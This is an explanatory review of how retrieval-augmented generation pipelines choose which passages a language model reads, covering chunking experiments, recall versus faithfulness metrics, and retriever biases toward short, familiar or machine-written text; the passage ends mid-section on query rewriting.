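# How document retrieval shapes what AI systems conclude, and how to audit it

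## How retrieval decides what a model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step selects passages from a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. This lets the model use material it wasn't trained on, such as a company's internal research or this morning's news, and cite a source for each claim. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, puts the size of modern production indexes at a hundred million passages or more, but the model typically reads only ten or twenty for any one question. A chain of steps determines which passages it reads. Most of these steps finish before the model reads anything, and any of them can drop a passage that matters to the answer.

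### From file to index

Before anyone asks a question, a parser extracts plain text from each file, and anything it cannot turn into text is left out. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, an unusually detailed public account of a hosted RAG service that closed in August 2026, listed images inside documents, including images of charts, graphs and tables, among the content the service could not parse. The original file usually survives, so a person could compare it with the extracted text, but only someone with a reason to look would do so. Google's hosted service deletes the raw file after 48 hours and keeps the processed data indefinitely, so customers can make that comparison only if they kept a copy of the file.

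The system then cuts the text into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as single units. OpenAI's default chunk, according to its *Retrieval* guide, is 800 tokens (words or fragments of words) long and shares 400 of them with the next, which reduces the risk of splitting a sentence from its context. Some pipelines also discard short leftover chunks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested chunks without overlap, and a filter that removed very short ones, on 500 questions about Wikipedia passages. Before any search took place, 23 questions had lost their answers with 80-token chunks, compared with 3 with 140-token chunks.

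Losses at this stage are probably small under sensible settings. Muthyam's worst case used chunks a tenth the size of OpenAI's default. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Singh (2026) found that more than 98% of the evidence in a set of Indian government regulations survived every combination of parser and chunking method. Nearly all the differences Singh measured came from ranking. Still, a chunk that a filter deletes leaves no trace unless the developer logs the deletion.

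Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, its embedding, which the system uses to compare texts by similarity. Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings*, the manual for a popular open-source library, gives one common model's input limit as 256 tokens and explains that the software cuts off anything longer. If a developer uses that model with 800-token chunks, each embedding represents only about the first third of its chunk. The rest is still stored, and the language model would read it if the chunk were retrieved, but it doesn't help an embedding search find the chunk. In a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a user pointed out that the software cuts the text without displaying a message. A reply said the limit is deliberate because it roughly matches the length of the texts used in training.

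The system stores the embeddings in an index that it can search quickly. A file still waiting in the queue isn't in the index yet. OpenAI's older service held a question for up to 60 seconds while newly attached files finished processing.

### From question to answer

Many systems rewrite the user's question before searching. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a standard stage of a RAG pipeline, in which the system may split the question into parts, add related terms, or draft a hypothetical answer and search with that. Rewriting can lose part of the question. In one of OpenAI's examples, "What are the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials?" becomes "safety regulations for hazardous materials", so the search no longer favors rules on transport over rules on storage. The rewritten query usually remains on record. OpenAI's sample record for its current file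 search tool shows a question about "deep research by OpenAI" rewritten as one about "deep research".

The retriever, which does the searching, then scores chunks against the query. Keyword methods, for which BM25 is the standard formula, give higher scores to chunks that share words with the query, while embedding methods give higher scores to chunks with a similar meaning. OpenAI's guide illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no keywords with the question but gets an embedding score of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares several keywords but gets 28%. Many systems blend the two methods. Developers can also set a minimum score, though OpenAI warns that a high one may exclude useful chunks.

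The system then makes its largest single cut, passing on only the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k. OpenAI's search function returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. With an index of a hundred million passages, a cutoff of 10 keeps one passage in ten million. The chunk ranked eleventh is excluded just like the one ranked last, even if it scored almost as high as the tenth.

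Some systems add a reranker, a slower and more thorough model that rescores a shortlist. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026), a first search fetched 30 chunks and a reranker kept the best 10. Such a reranker can move a chunk from thirtieth place into the top 10, but it can't recover one that the first search left out of the 30.

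Finally, the system puts the remaining chunks into the model's prompt. It may remove near-duplicates or prefer recent sources, and it must limit how much text it includes. OpenAI's older service, for example, allowed up to 20 chunks and 16,000 tokens for most models. When Muthyam's system retrieved five chunks per question, it found a chunk from the right source passage for 83.4% of questions, but the answer appeared in the prompt for only 79.6%. Even when the answer is in the prompt, the model can fail to use it. Muthyam's system gave its best answers with three chunks and worse ones with five. This decline is weak evidence about current systems, because the experiment used a small, older model with room for only about 500 tokens.

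Very little of this reaches the person reading the answer. According to OpenAI's *File search* guide, the tool returns an answer with citations to files, and includes the search results only if the developer requests them. Those results contain the selected chunks and their scores, but not the chunks that narrowly missed selection. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, illustrates what a fuller record would contain: a versioned snapshot of the collection, a trace of what the system retrieved and kept, and a list of the evidence that would suffice for each answer. Its checks on these return either a score or an explicit "unknown". Someone has to compile the list of sufficient evidence beforehand, and that step takes the most work.

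Instead of making this single pass, a deep research agent runs many searches in turn, decides what to open and when to stop, and writes a report. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of search and language researchers, contrasts "naive" RAG, a fixed pipeline from retrieval to generation, with active systems in which the generating model can start further searches, for instance to reduce its uncertainty. Each of a deep research agent's searches has all the weak points described above, and the agent adds its own. It may pass over a result without opening it, or stop searching too early. Its first results can also shape the wording of later queries, so that an early slant persists. But a differently worded query can reach passages that the first one could not, and an agent that looks for objections has some chance of finding them. The agent's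 queries and opened pages also form a fuller record than a single pass produces, provided the operator keeps it.

### Counting what a search finds and misses

Search engineers and lawyers describe these losses with the same few ratios. For example, a collection might hold 10,000 documents, 200 of which bear on a question. If a search selects 2,000 documents, the other 8,000 are the excluded pool, which lawyers also call the null set or discard pile.

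| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |
| Missed (excluded pool) | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of all relevant documents that the search found: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of selected documents that are relevant: 120 of 2,000, or 6%.
- **Richness** is the share of the whole collection that is relevant: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
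- **Elusion rate** is the share of the excluded pool that is relevant: 80 of 8,000, or 1%.

An elusion rate of 1% sounds like success, yet this search missed two relevant documents in every five. The excluded pool is so much larger than the set of relevant documents that a tiny share of it can be a large share of them:

recall = relevant found ÷ (relevant found + elusion rate × size of excluded pool)

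RAG is an extreme case of this because the retriever excludes nearly the whole collection. Suppose it returns 10 chunks from a million and all 10 are relevant, so precision is perfect. If one in 100,000 of the excluded chunks is also relevant, the model misses about ten relevant chunks and recall is about half.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) applies the same table to RAG but counts pairs of a query and a passage, since a passage that is relevant to one question may be useless for the next. It also distinguishes failure to retrieve the right passage from the better-studied failure in which the model has the right passage and ignores or contradicts it.

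### What the usual checks examine

The checks that developers can run on live questions don't fill in the lower row of that table. The best known check, faithfulness, measures whether the passages the model was given support its answer. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, treats it as the primary quantitative safeguard against hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

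A widely used version comes from Ragas, an open-source framework that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed to work without human-written reference answers. A language model breaks the answer into a set of statements, S, and judges which of them it can infer from the retrieved text. If V is the set of supported statements, then

faithfulness = |V| ÷ |S|

When Es and colleagues had people choose the more faithful of two answers, Ragas's faithfulness score matched their choice 95% of the time. Ragas also scores whether the answer addresses the question and whether the retrieved text is focused. The focus score is the share of retrieved sentences that help answer the question. It penalizes a retriever for returning irrelevant text but not for missing relevant text, so a retriever that returned only one relevant sentence and missed forty others would get full marks.

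ARES (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), a rival framework, is statistically more careful. It trains a separate judge model for each score and uses about 150 or more human-labelled examples to put confidence intervals around the results. Those judges still work from the question, the returned passages and the answer. Joshi and colleagues conclude that neither framework can detect what the retriever missed. They describe a research assistant answering a question about a central bank's latest decision from the policy statement and the lead news story, without reading the new economic projections or the recorded dissents in the same collection.

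Citation checks have the same limit because they compare a sentence with the source it cites. They can even pass an answer built on the wrong document. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system for screening possible breaches of environmental law, notes that a report citing a wrongly retrieved condition can still count as faithful. The system's developers therefore added a separate check of plant scope.

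Bal and Puhan's experiment shows how little faithfulness can change when retrieval gets worse. They ran five retrieval methods on the same 250 questions, with the same model writing the answers. The score for whether the retrieved text contained everything needed ranged from 0.775 to 0.887. Faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902, so an operator watching only that number would have seen no difference worth acting on. Faithfulness rose to 0.978 with no retrieved text at all, but this result is less useful than the flat scores because it is a quirk of their software, which had no text for the answer to contradict. Under the Ragas formula, an unsupported answer should score near zero. One model wrote and graded the answers, which Bal and Puhan acknowledge is a weakness.

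Developers can measure recall if they have something to measure it against. The Ragas software includes a recall metric that splits a reference answer into claims and checks whether the retrieved text supports each one. Ragas' *Context Recall* page states that the metric "always requires a reference to compare against". This works in a test suite, but nobody has the reference answer to a live question. Even in a test, if the person who wrote the reference overlooked the contrary evidence, a retriever's score doesn't drop when it misses that evidence too. Hagen and colleagues warn that even a careful human assessor may fail to notice an omission in an answer that looks correct on its surface.

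In an invented example, a county engineer asks an assistant that searches twenty years of maintenance files, "Does deck sealant extend the life of our bridges?" The retriever returns five passages: a supplier's brochure, two reports from the first year of a trial, a budget memo and a council minute. All five are favourable and use much the same words as the question. The assistant answers yes in six sentences, each with a citation. Below the cutoff are fourteen inspection notes from later years, which record water trapped under "treated spans" and decks that needed early replacement. None of them contains the word "sealant". All five retrieved passages are on topic, all six sentences are faithful to them, and every citation is correct. But recall is only 5 out of 19 relevant passages, and an engineer who had read all nineteen would probably tell the county to stop sealing.

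Lawyers faced this problem long before RAG existed. A party to a lawsuit often has to search its own files for relevant documents and give them to an opponent, who has reason to suspect that the search left out the damaging ones. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software trained on human relevance decisions ranks or classifies the documents. Because opponents can contest the result, the field has had to develop ways to estimate what its searches missed. One is the elusion test, in which people label a random sample of the excluded documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari name TAR and the screening of studies for systematic reviews as the closest forerunners of their own audit method. They prove that it is impossible to determine how much a search missed from labels on the retrieved documents alone.

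## Experiments on how documents are cut into chunks

A retriever can only rank the chunks it has. If a cut separates a warning from the advice it applies to, better ranking may not retrieve both.

Developers can cut documents into chunks in several ways. Fixed-size chunking cuts the text after a set number of characters, words or tokens, even mid-sentence. Sentence chunking collects whole sentences until it reaches a size limit. Recursive chunking splits a document at paragraph breaks, then splits any piece that is still too long at line breaks, and then at spaces. Semantic chunking computes an embedding for each sentence and cuts where adjacent embeddings differ sharply, which often marks a change of topic. Structure-aware chunking follows the document's own divisions, such as the sections of a statute. In the most expensive methods, a language model reads the text and chooses where to cut.

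With any chunking method, larger chunks preserve more context but mix more topics. De Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026), in *Adaptive Chunking*, measured both effects on 33 legal, technical and social science documents. Five-sentence chunks stayed closest to a single topic, but they separated about 14% of pronouns from the names they referred to. Recursive splitting into chunks of up to 1,100 tokens separated only 1%, but the chunks mixed more topics.

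### How a cut can lose evidence

Suppose a clinic's guideline reads: "We recommend a daily aspirin for adults over 60 who have already had a heart attack. For everyone else in this age group, the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit." If a fixed-size cut falls after "60", one chunk ends with "We recommend a daily aspirin for adults over 60" and the next begins with "who have already had a heart attack".

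A 65-year-old with a healthy heart asks the clinic's assistant, "Should I take aspirin every day at my age?" The chunk with the recommendation matches the question closely. The chunk with the warning mentions neither aspirin nor an age, so it ranks lower and may miss the cutoff. If it does, the assistant says yes and cites a guideline that recommends the opposite for this patient, and a faithfulness check would pass the answer.

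Sentence chunking would keep the condition about heart attacks, but the warning could still end up in the next chunk. Cutting only at paragraph breaks would keep the whole passage together.

Under section 112(1) of the German Civil Code, a minor with permission to run a business can enter into any transaction that the business entails. The next sentence makes an exception for transactions that need a family court's approval. In *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026), a language model chose the chunk boundaries and cut between these two sentences. The system avoids the worst consequence, retrieving the rule without its exception, by searching small pieces but returning the whole section each piece came from. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for questions about labour law, stores each such exception as a separate chunk with a permanent link to its rule.

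Filters that remove short chunks can delete evidence. The filter in Muthyam's experiment removed chunks shorter than about 20 tokens. It would delete the last 15 tokens of a 175-token passage cut into 80-token chunks, but keep the last 35 if the chunks were 140 tokens long. Of the 500 answers, 23 were lost at a chunk size of 80, 14 at 100, 9 at 120 and 3 at 140, though these counts also include answers that a chunk boundary cut in two. Developers have a reason to remove tiny chunks, which can take up places in the top-k without contributing much. De Moura Júnior and colleagues' system merges them with their neighbours instead, which solves the same problem without losing text.

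Finally, a chunk that covers several topics can rank poorly for all of them. Suppose a chunk's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, and its topics are unrelated. A sentence that matches a question perfectly would score 1 by itself, but a chunk that gives equal space to that sentence's topic and others would score 1/√n, where n is the number of topics. That is 0.71 for two topics and 0.5 for four. A chunk entirely about a loosely related topic could score 0.6 and rank above the four-topic chunk that contains the answer. Real embeddings aren't this tidy, but Prior and colleagues suggest that such averaging may explain why methods that pooled several legal provisions found fewer of the relevant ones.

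### Same model, different chunks

De Moura Júnior and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that chunking affects answers. They used GPT-4.1 to write three questions about each of their 33 documents. They then varied the chunks while keeping the same search method, reranker, prompt and answering model, also GPT-4.1. Their adaptive method cuts each document in four ways, scores the results on five measures, such as whether paragraphs and tables stay whole, and keeps the best version. The model answered 65 of the 99 questions with these chunks, compared with 49 using a standard recursive splitter and 49 using one chunk per page. For the rest, it replied that it didn't know.

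These counts include wrong answers. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and their average correctness was 78% with adaptive chunks, 70% with recursive chunks and 73% with pages. Multiplying these averages by the number of answers gives the equivalent of about 51 fully correct answers to the 99 questions with adaptive chunks, 34 with recursive chunks and 36 with pages. Much of the difference came from refusals, which a user can at least see.

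The experiment doesn't show that choosing a method for each document caused the improvement. The adaptive chunks also went through a clean-up step that merged tiny chunks and split oversized ones, while the chunks from the two baselines did not. A single recursive splitter with the same clean-up scored almost as well on the five measures (90.7% against 91.1%), but it wasn't included in the question test.

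Chunks can also be too small. In *Retrieval Granularity as Evidence Design in Small-Model RAG Question Answering*, Ke, Yang and Xu (2026) used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on several facts. With 256-token chunks and a blend of keyword and embedding search, their system found 96% of the supporting facts, and its answers had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.68. With single sentences and keyword search alone, it found 78% of the facts and had an F1 of 0.62. Because the search method changed along with the chunks, chunking may explain only part of the gap. Single sentences did especially badly on questions that needed three or more facts.

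*ContextFact* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a better-controlled comparison in a different setting, the memory of conversational agents. It compared storing whole facts, with the context needed to interpret them, to storing the same facts split into sentences or smaller statements. Whole facts led to more accurate answers at every tested limit on the amount of retrieved text.

A simple chunking method can do as well as a more sophisticated one. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) tested four methods on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers in Wikipedia. The study varied chunk size from 50 to 500 tokens and filled the prompt to the same length each time, so no method gained by delivering more text. Sentence chunking matched semantic chunking up to about 5,000 tokens of retrieved text,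 and both did better than fixed-size chunking.

They also found no measurable gain from overlap between chunks, and a 20% overlap increases the number of chunks by a quarter. Ke and colleagues likewise found that overlap made little difference. But a short fact such as a date is seldom split between chunks, so neither result is much evidence about whether overlap helps keep a recommendation with its conditions.

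Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, found no benefit from grouping similar sentences into chunks. They asked ten questions about each of 13 theses, using small models that run on a mid-range computer. On questions specific to a thesis, the median answer score was about 0.65 with fixed-size or recursive chunks and 0.40 with grouped sentences. The evidence is weak because the score combines relevance to the question with faithfulness, and the faithfulness calculation failed 44% of the time. The target size was also only three sentences for the grouped chunks, against 150 words for the others, so chunk size may explain the difference.

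In a larger comparison, *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026) ran eight methods on eleven collections and stopped any run that took longer than 48 hours. Fixed-size cutting took less than a second per collection, and its answers averaged 3.76 out of 5, against 3.86 for the best method that finished every collection. A method in which a language model chooses the cuts had the highest average, 4.35, but it finished only three of the eight collections on which they scored answers. Fixed-size chunks averaged 4.33 on the same three.

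### Why the studies disagree about the best method

Two other studies found fixed-size cutting among the worst methods. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compared 36 methods across six subjects and five embedding models. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, two-paragraph chunks averaged 0.459 and fixed chunks of 100 characters averaged 0.244. Prior and colleagues compared 21 approaches on 525 everyday legal questions. Cutting by subsection put 47% of the relevant sections in the top ten, cutting by section put 46% there, and fixed-size windows did worst.

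| Study | Fixed-size chunks | Material | Result for fixed-size chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaukat and colleagues | 50 tokens or 100 characters | Texts from six subjects | Among the worst of 36 methods |
| Prior and colleagues | Several sizes | German Civil Code | Among the worst of 21 approaches |
| Bennani and Moslonka | 50 to 500 tokens | Wikipedia | Behind sentence and semantic chunks |
| Kreileder and colleagues | 150 words | Theses | Ahead of grouped sentences |
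| Śmigielski and colleagues | 512 tokens | Books, papers, encyclopedia articles | Close to the best |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use "fixed-size" to mean different things. A chunk of 100 characters is about one sentence long and can rarely contain a complete answer, yet Shaukat and colleagues' automated judge gave full marks only to a chunk that completely supported the reference answer by itself. Their system also returned five chunks regardless of length, so longer chunks provided more text. Their result is good evidence against tiny chunks, but it provides little evidence about the 512-token chunks that did well for Śmigielski and colleagues.

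The effect of chunking also depends on document length. In one collection that Śmigielski and colleagues used, the longest document has 2,003 characters, which fits in roughly one 512-token chunk. Chunking can make little difference there, and all eight methods found a relevant chunk for 49% to 52% of questions. On full-length books, average answer scores ranged from 1.45 to 2.10 out of 5.

Some scoring rules also favor particular methods. The answer key for the German questions lists whole sections, the same units that the winning methods preserve. The result can still be valid, since lawmakers drew those boundaries to keep related rules together, but it may not carry over to documents with a looser structure. The best method also varied by subject in Shaukat and colleagues' experiment, where groups of paragraphs did best in law and mathematics, and chunks of varying size did best in biology,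 physics and health.

The evidence supports avoiding very small chunks and keeping a document's natural units together. It doesn't support using a language model to choose the cuts without first testing that method on the documents in question. On the German code, the method took 9 to 12 hours to build an index, compared with 51 seconds for cutting by section, and it found fewer of the relevant sections.

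### Why more chunks don't steadily improve answers

Passing more chunks to the model can make up for a bad cut, but it can also make answers worse. If a missing warning ranks twelfth, a cutoff of 15 will include it. In Muthyam's experiment, answers were best with three chunks. Moving from two chunks to five raised the share of questions with the answer in the prompt from 70% to 80% but lowered average F1 from 0.51 to 0.43.

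Muthyam suggests that the extra text may have distracted the model or run into the input limit. The limit is probably the main cause, because the prompt put the question after the retrieved text, so a long set of chunks could push the question past the limit. The scores fit this explanation. With 140-token chunks and no reranking, F1 rose from 0.32 with four chunks to 0.52 with five, and a model struggling with too much text would be unlikely to improve when given more.

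Muthyam also deliberately damaged retrieval in some of the 56 runs. When each retrieved chunk had a 10% chance of being swapped for a random one, F1 averaged 0.55, and at 30% it averaged 0.44. The swaps removed useful chunks and added useless ones. *Q-RAG* (2025) suggests that losing useful chunks does more harm. In its tests with three newer models, accuracy depended mainly on whether the right chunks were present, and a moderate number of irrelevant ones did not lower it.

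Larger amounts of retrieved text can still lower answer quality. Bennani and Moslonka, who used a model with 8 billion parameters, found that quality held steady up to about 2,500 tokens and was 4% to 5% lower at 10,000. Over the full range tested, from 500 to 10,000 tokens, refusals fell from about 30% of questions to 11%, so an operator who counted only refusals would see an improvement and miss the drop in quality.

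Extra text may add little even where it does no harm. *VistaTree* (2026), a study of long documents with images, increased the retrieved text from 2,000 tokens to 26,000 and raised F1 only from 38.1 to 40.4 out of 100. In a sample of 30 documents, the larger amount covered 99.5% of the pages that contained evidence, but the share of retrieved passages that were relevant fell from 15.2% to 3.5%. The coverage measure counts any passage from the right page, even one without the answer.

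Questions that depend on several facts are harder still, because finding one fact doesn't help much without the others. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) raised the cutoff from three chunks to eight on HotpotQA questions, but this helped only partly. One model scored 0.63 on the study's measure with eight chunks, compared with 0.79 with all the candidate text. Skipping retrieval may therefore be better for collections small enough to fit in the prompt.

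### Contested conclusions

Nearly all these experiments score answers against a known correct one. They show that chunking can make a system answer wrongly or not at all, but not whether it pushes answers towards one side of a dispute. It plausibly could, because qualifiers often come after the main claim and refer back to it with words such as "this" or "in such cases", so a chunk containing only the qualifier may match few questions. If retrieval then misses qualifiers more often than claims, answers will tend to sound more certain than the documents justify. A correctness score would show some extra errors, but not that they err in the same direction.

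The closest test comes from automated fact-checking, where the output is a verdict. *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viral story that an Indian police inspector had been posted to the area where her father drives a rickshaw. A fact-checking article found that she works 200 kilometres from home and that her family owns several shops. Semantic chunking put the false story and the start of the investigation in one chunk, and the final correction in another, mixed with the website's navigation text. The paper's own method, which looks for a change of topic by comparing groups of three sentences instead of single sentences, kept the story and the correction together.

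Kumar and colleagues then tested their models' verdicts on 3,216 claims about the war between Russia and Ukraine, each labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. On macro-F1, which gives the three verdicts equal weight, the models scored 0.71 to 0.72 with sentence chunks, 0.78 to 0.79 with semantic chunks and 0.89 to 0.90 with SEEK. The gain was much smaller on a second set of claims. For sources and languages seen in training, scores there were 0.60 to 0.65 with the older methods and 0.64 to 0.67 with SEEK. The models were fine-tuned for the task, so a general-purpose assistant might respond differently.

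*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also found that chunk length affects verdicts. Its fact-checking system did worse with chunks of fewer than five sentences and best with chunks of 15, when it labelled 94% of claims correctly. Both studies score verdicts against an answer key, but neither reports whether changing the chunks moves the errors towards "supported" or "refuted".

No published study appears to have tested whether chunking slants an answer, but an existing method could be adapted to do so. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) gives a model three whole articles on the same subject with different political positions and counts how many of each article's biased facts appear in the answer. Repeating the count with the articles cut up in several ways would test whether chunking changes the slant.

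## Experiments on which passages retrievers prefer

Even when every chunk is intact, the model reads only the few that the retriever scores highest. A passage's score depends partly on how well it answers the question, but some retrievers also give higher scores to passages that are short, name a familiar answer or were written by a language model. Researchers call these patterns preferences or biases, though a retriever has no aims.

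### How a preference enters the score

An embedding retriever usually scores a passage by multiplying its embedding by the question's, number by number, and adding up the results. If h(q) is the question's embedding and h(d) is the passage's, the score is their inner product:

score(q, d) = h(q) · h(d)

The system computes h(d) when it builds the index, before it receives a question. This single list of numbers, often 768 long, must represent the whole passage, and it reflects the passage's style and length as well as its meaning.

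Developers usually train the embedding model on questions, each paired with a passage that people marked as relevant and others that the training treats as irrelevant. Training raises the score of the first and lowers the scores of the rest. Any feature that separates the two groups helps, even if it has nothing to do with the question. If the relevant passages happen to be more fluent, fluency will raise a passage's score. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, write the result as an approximate sum:

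score ≈ match in meaning + effect of surface features

A retriever's small preference for surface features such as style can change the order of two passages with close scores. Suppose one passage answers the question and scores 0.70 for meaning, while another nearly answers it and scores 0.68. If the second gains 0.05 for its style, it ranks first, and if the cutoff falls between them, the model never receives the passage that answers the question.

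Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured several retriever preferences in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, using 250 questions per test. Retrievers gave higher scores to shorter documents, to documents with the answer near the start, and to documents that repeated a name or spelled it as the question did. In a final test, retrievers chose between a document that kept naming the subject of the question but lacked the answer and one that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. None of the eight retrievers chose the document with the answer more than 8% of the time. Few real passages are this extreme, but a chunk that covers several topics has a milder form of the same problem.

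### Search-by-answer bias

Most embedding models start out as language models, which already encode many facts. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether those facts bias retrieval towards passages that contain an expected answer.

One of their questions is "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" The database answer is India, and the researchers drew Bulgaria as an alternative from the answers to similar questions. They first measured how strongly the model favored India when completing the phrase "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", without showing it any passage:

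x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

The retriever then scored two passages, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both address the question, and they differ only in the country named. If the retriever matched only the person and the relation asked about, x wouldn't predict the gap between the two scores.

The value of x predicted the gap for all eight retrievers, each tested on 1,000 examples. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, so x accounted for about 4% to 27% of the variation in the gap. The familiar answer is also correct here, so ranking it first does no harm by itself.

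The harder test rules out that explanation. It pairs "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected answer but doesn't address the question, with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which addresses the question but gives a false answer. A retriever that chose passages by how well they address the question would never choose the first.

| Retriever | Correlation, same relation | Chose familiar answer | Correlation, wrong relation | Chose wrong relation |
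|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

The 8B model chose the wrong relation 75% of the time in the half of the examples where it most favored the familiar answer. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to grow as the underlying models encode more facts. The table partly supports this, since the largest model has the highest rates in both tests, but the 4B model has a higher correlation in the first. The facts probably come from the models' original training, because every correlation was still positive when the researchers recomputed x using each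 language model as it was before retrieval training.

These passages are single sentences made from templates, whereas real passages are longer and mention many people and places. The rates in the harder test also depend heavily on which wrong relation the template uses. For the 8B model, they ranged from 0% for questions about diplomatic relations to 100% for questions about what kind of thing something is. The correlations are more consistent. Within single types of relation, 84 of 91 were positive in the first test and 75 of 91 in the second.

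The examples aren't a random sample of questions either. Avigad and colleagues used only answers that the model represents as a single token, and only cases where it already favored the database answer. The second filter kept 59% to 84% of the candidates, depending on the model, so the reported percentages describe only cases where the bias had a chance to appear.

A further test used ordinary passages and questions with several correct answers from the QAMPARI collection. For each question, the researchers picked a correct answer that the model ranked among its five most likely and compared it with correct answers ranked below twentieth. All eight retrievers tended to place evidence for the more likely answer higher in their top 100 results. This test is closer to real use, but familiar answers may also have more or clearer passages written about them, which could contribute to the result.

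The bias helps when someone wants a well-known fact, but retrieval is least necessary then. It hurts when the facts have changed or a question has several valid answers, such as different treatments for one illness. It might also lower the ranking of evidence for the less familiar side of a dispute, though the study tested names and categories rather than arguments.

### Machine-written text

Earlier studies had reported that embedding retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Two 2026 papers investigated which stage of training produces this preference. In both, retrievers searched collections that contained each human-written passage alongside a language model's rewrite of it.

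Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Five had been trained mainly on labelled relevance data such as MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with the relevant passages marked. All five favoured the machine-written versions of passages on every dataset, although nine of the 70 results weren't statistically significant. Results for the other retrievers were mixed. Among general-purpose embedding models, GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12. The researchers then used MS MARCO to further train three retrievers that had been trained without relevance labels, and 34 of the 42 results shifted towards machine-written text.

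Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reached the same conclusion with four models and two datasets. The clearest case is Contriever, which, before training on MS MARCO, ranked the correct human-written passage first for 28% of a set of scientific claims and the machine-written version first for 23%. After training, the figures were 24% and 31%. The two AugTriever models are weaker evidence because the same training left them barely working. The share of scientific claims for which they ranked a correct passage of either kind first fell from over 45% to under 10%.

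The papers differ on how general the effect is. Huang and colleagues emphasize relevance labels, but Xion and Nejdl found that the choice of training text can reverse the result. Contriever trained on questions about human-written Wikipedia passages ranked the human version first for 42% of test questions and the machine version first for 15%. After training on machine-written versions of the same passages, the figures were 22% for the human version and 37% for the machine version. Relevance labels therefore don't create a preference for machine-written text unless the training data contains something that makes such text look relevant.

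One possible explanation is predictability. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked relevant in MS MARCO are easier for a language model to predict than the rest of the collection, and that machine-written passages are easier to predict than human ones. A retriever could learn to score predictable passages higher, and so score machine-written ones higher too. Xion and Nejdl tested a version of this directly by checking whether each retriever gave the higher score to the passage its own encoder found more predictable. This happened about half the time, as it would by chance. Predictability is probably a minor factor at most, since even in Huang and colleagues' data its correlation with the score was only about 0.02 to 0.03 in magnitude.

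The case for a broader set of surface features is stronger, because the preference changed when the training did. On a scale from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written), the average lean was −0.11 when the irrelevant examples used in training came from the general collection. It shrank to −0.02 when they were passages people had marked as relevant to other questions, which share the same surface features. But this change also made the retriever less accurate and altered how hard the examples were, so surface features may not explain the whole difference.

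They also found a remedy that needs no retraining. It estimates the average difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human-written passages, then removes that component from every passage's embedding. In five retrievers, this reduced the average bias by 33% to 90%.

Keyword search, by contrast, shows no consistent preference for human-written or machine-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). None of these experiments measured how often public AI search services return machine-written pages.

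### Does rewriting the question remove bias?

Rewriting the question before the search might weaken some of these preferences. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this with six retrievers, using Fayyaz and colleagues' paired documents. In the simplest, a language model rephrases the question. In HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical passage answering the question, and the system searches with that passage. Query2Doc adds such a passage to the original question. The other two are versions of HyDE and Query2Doc in which the researchers first trained the model on the article behind each test pair.

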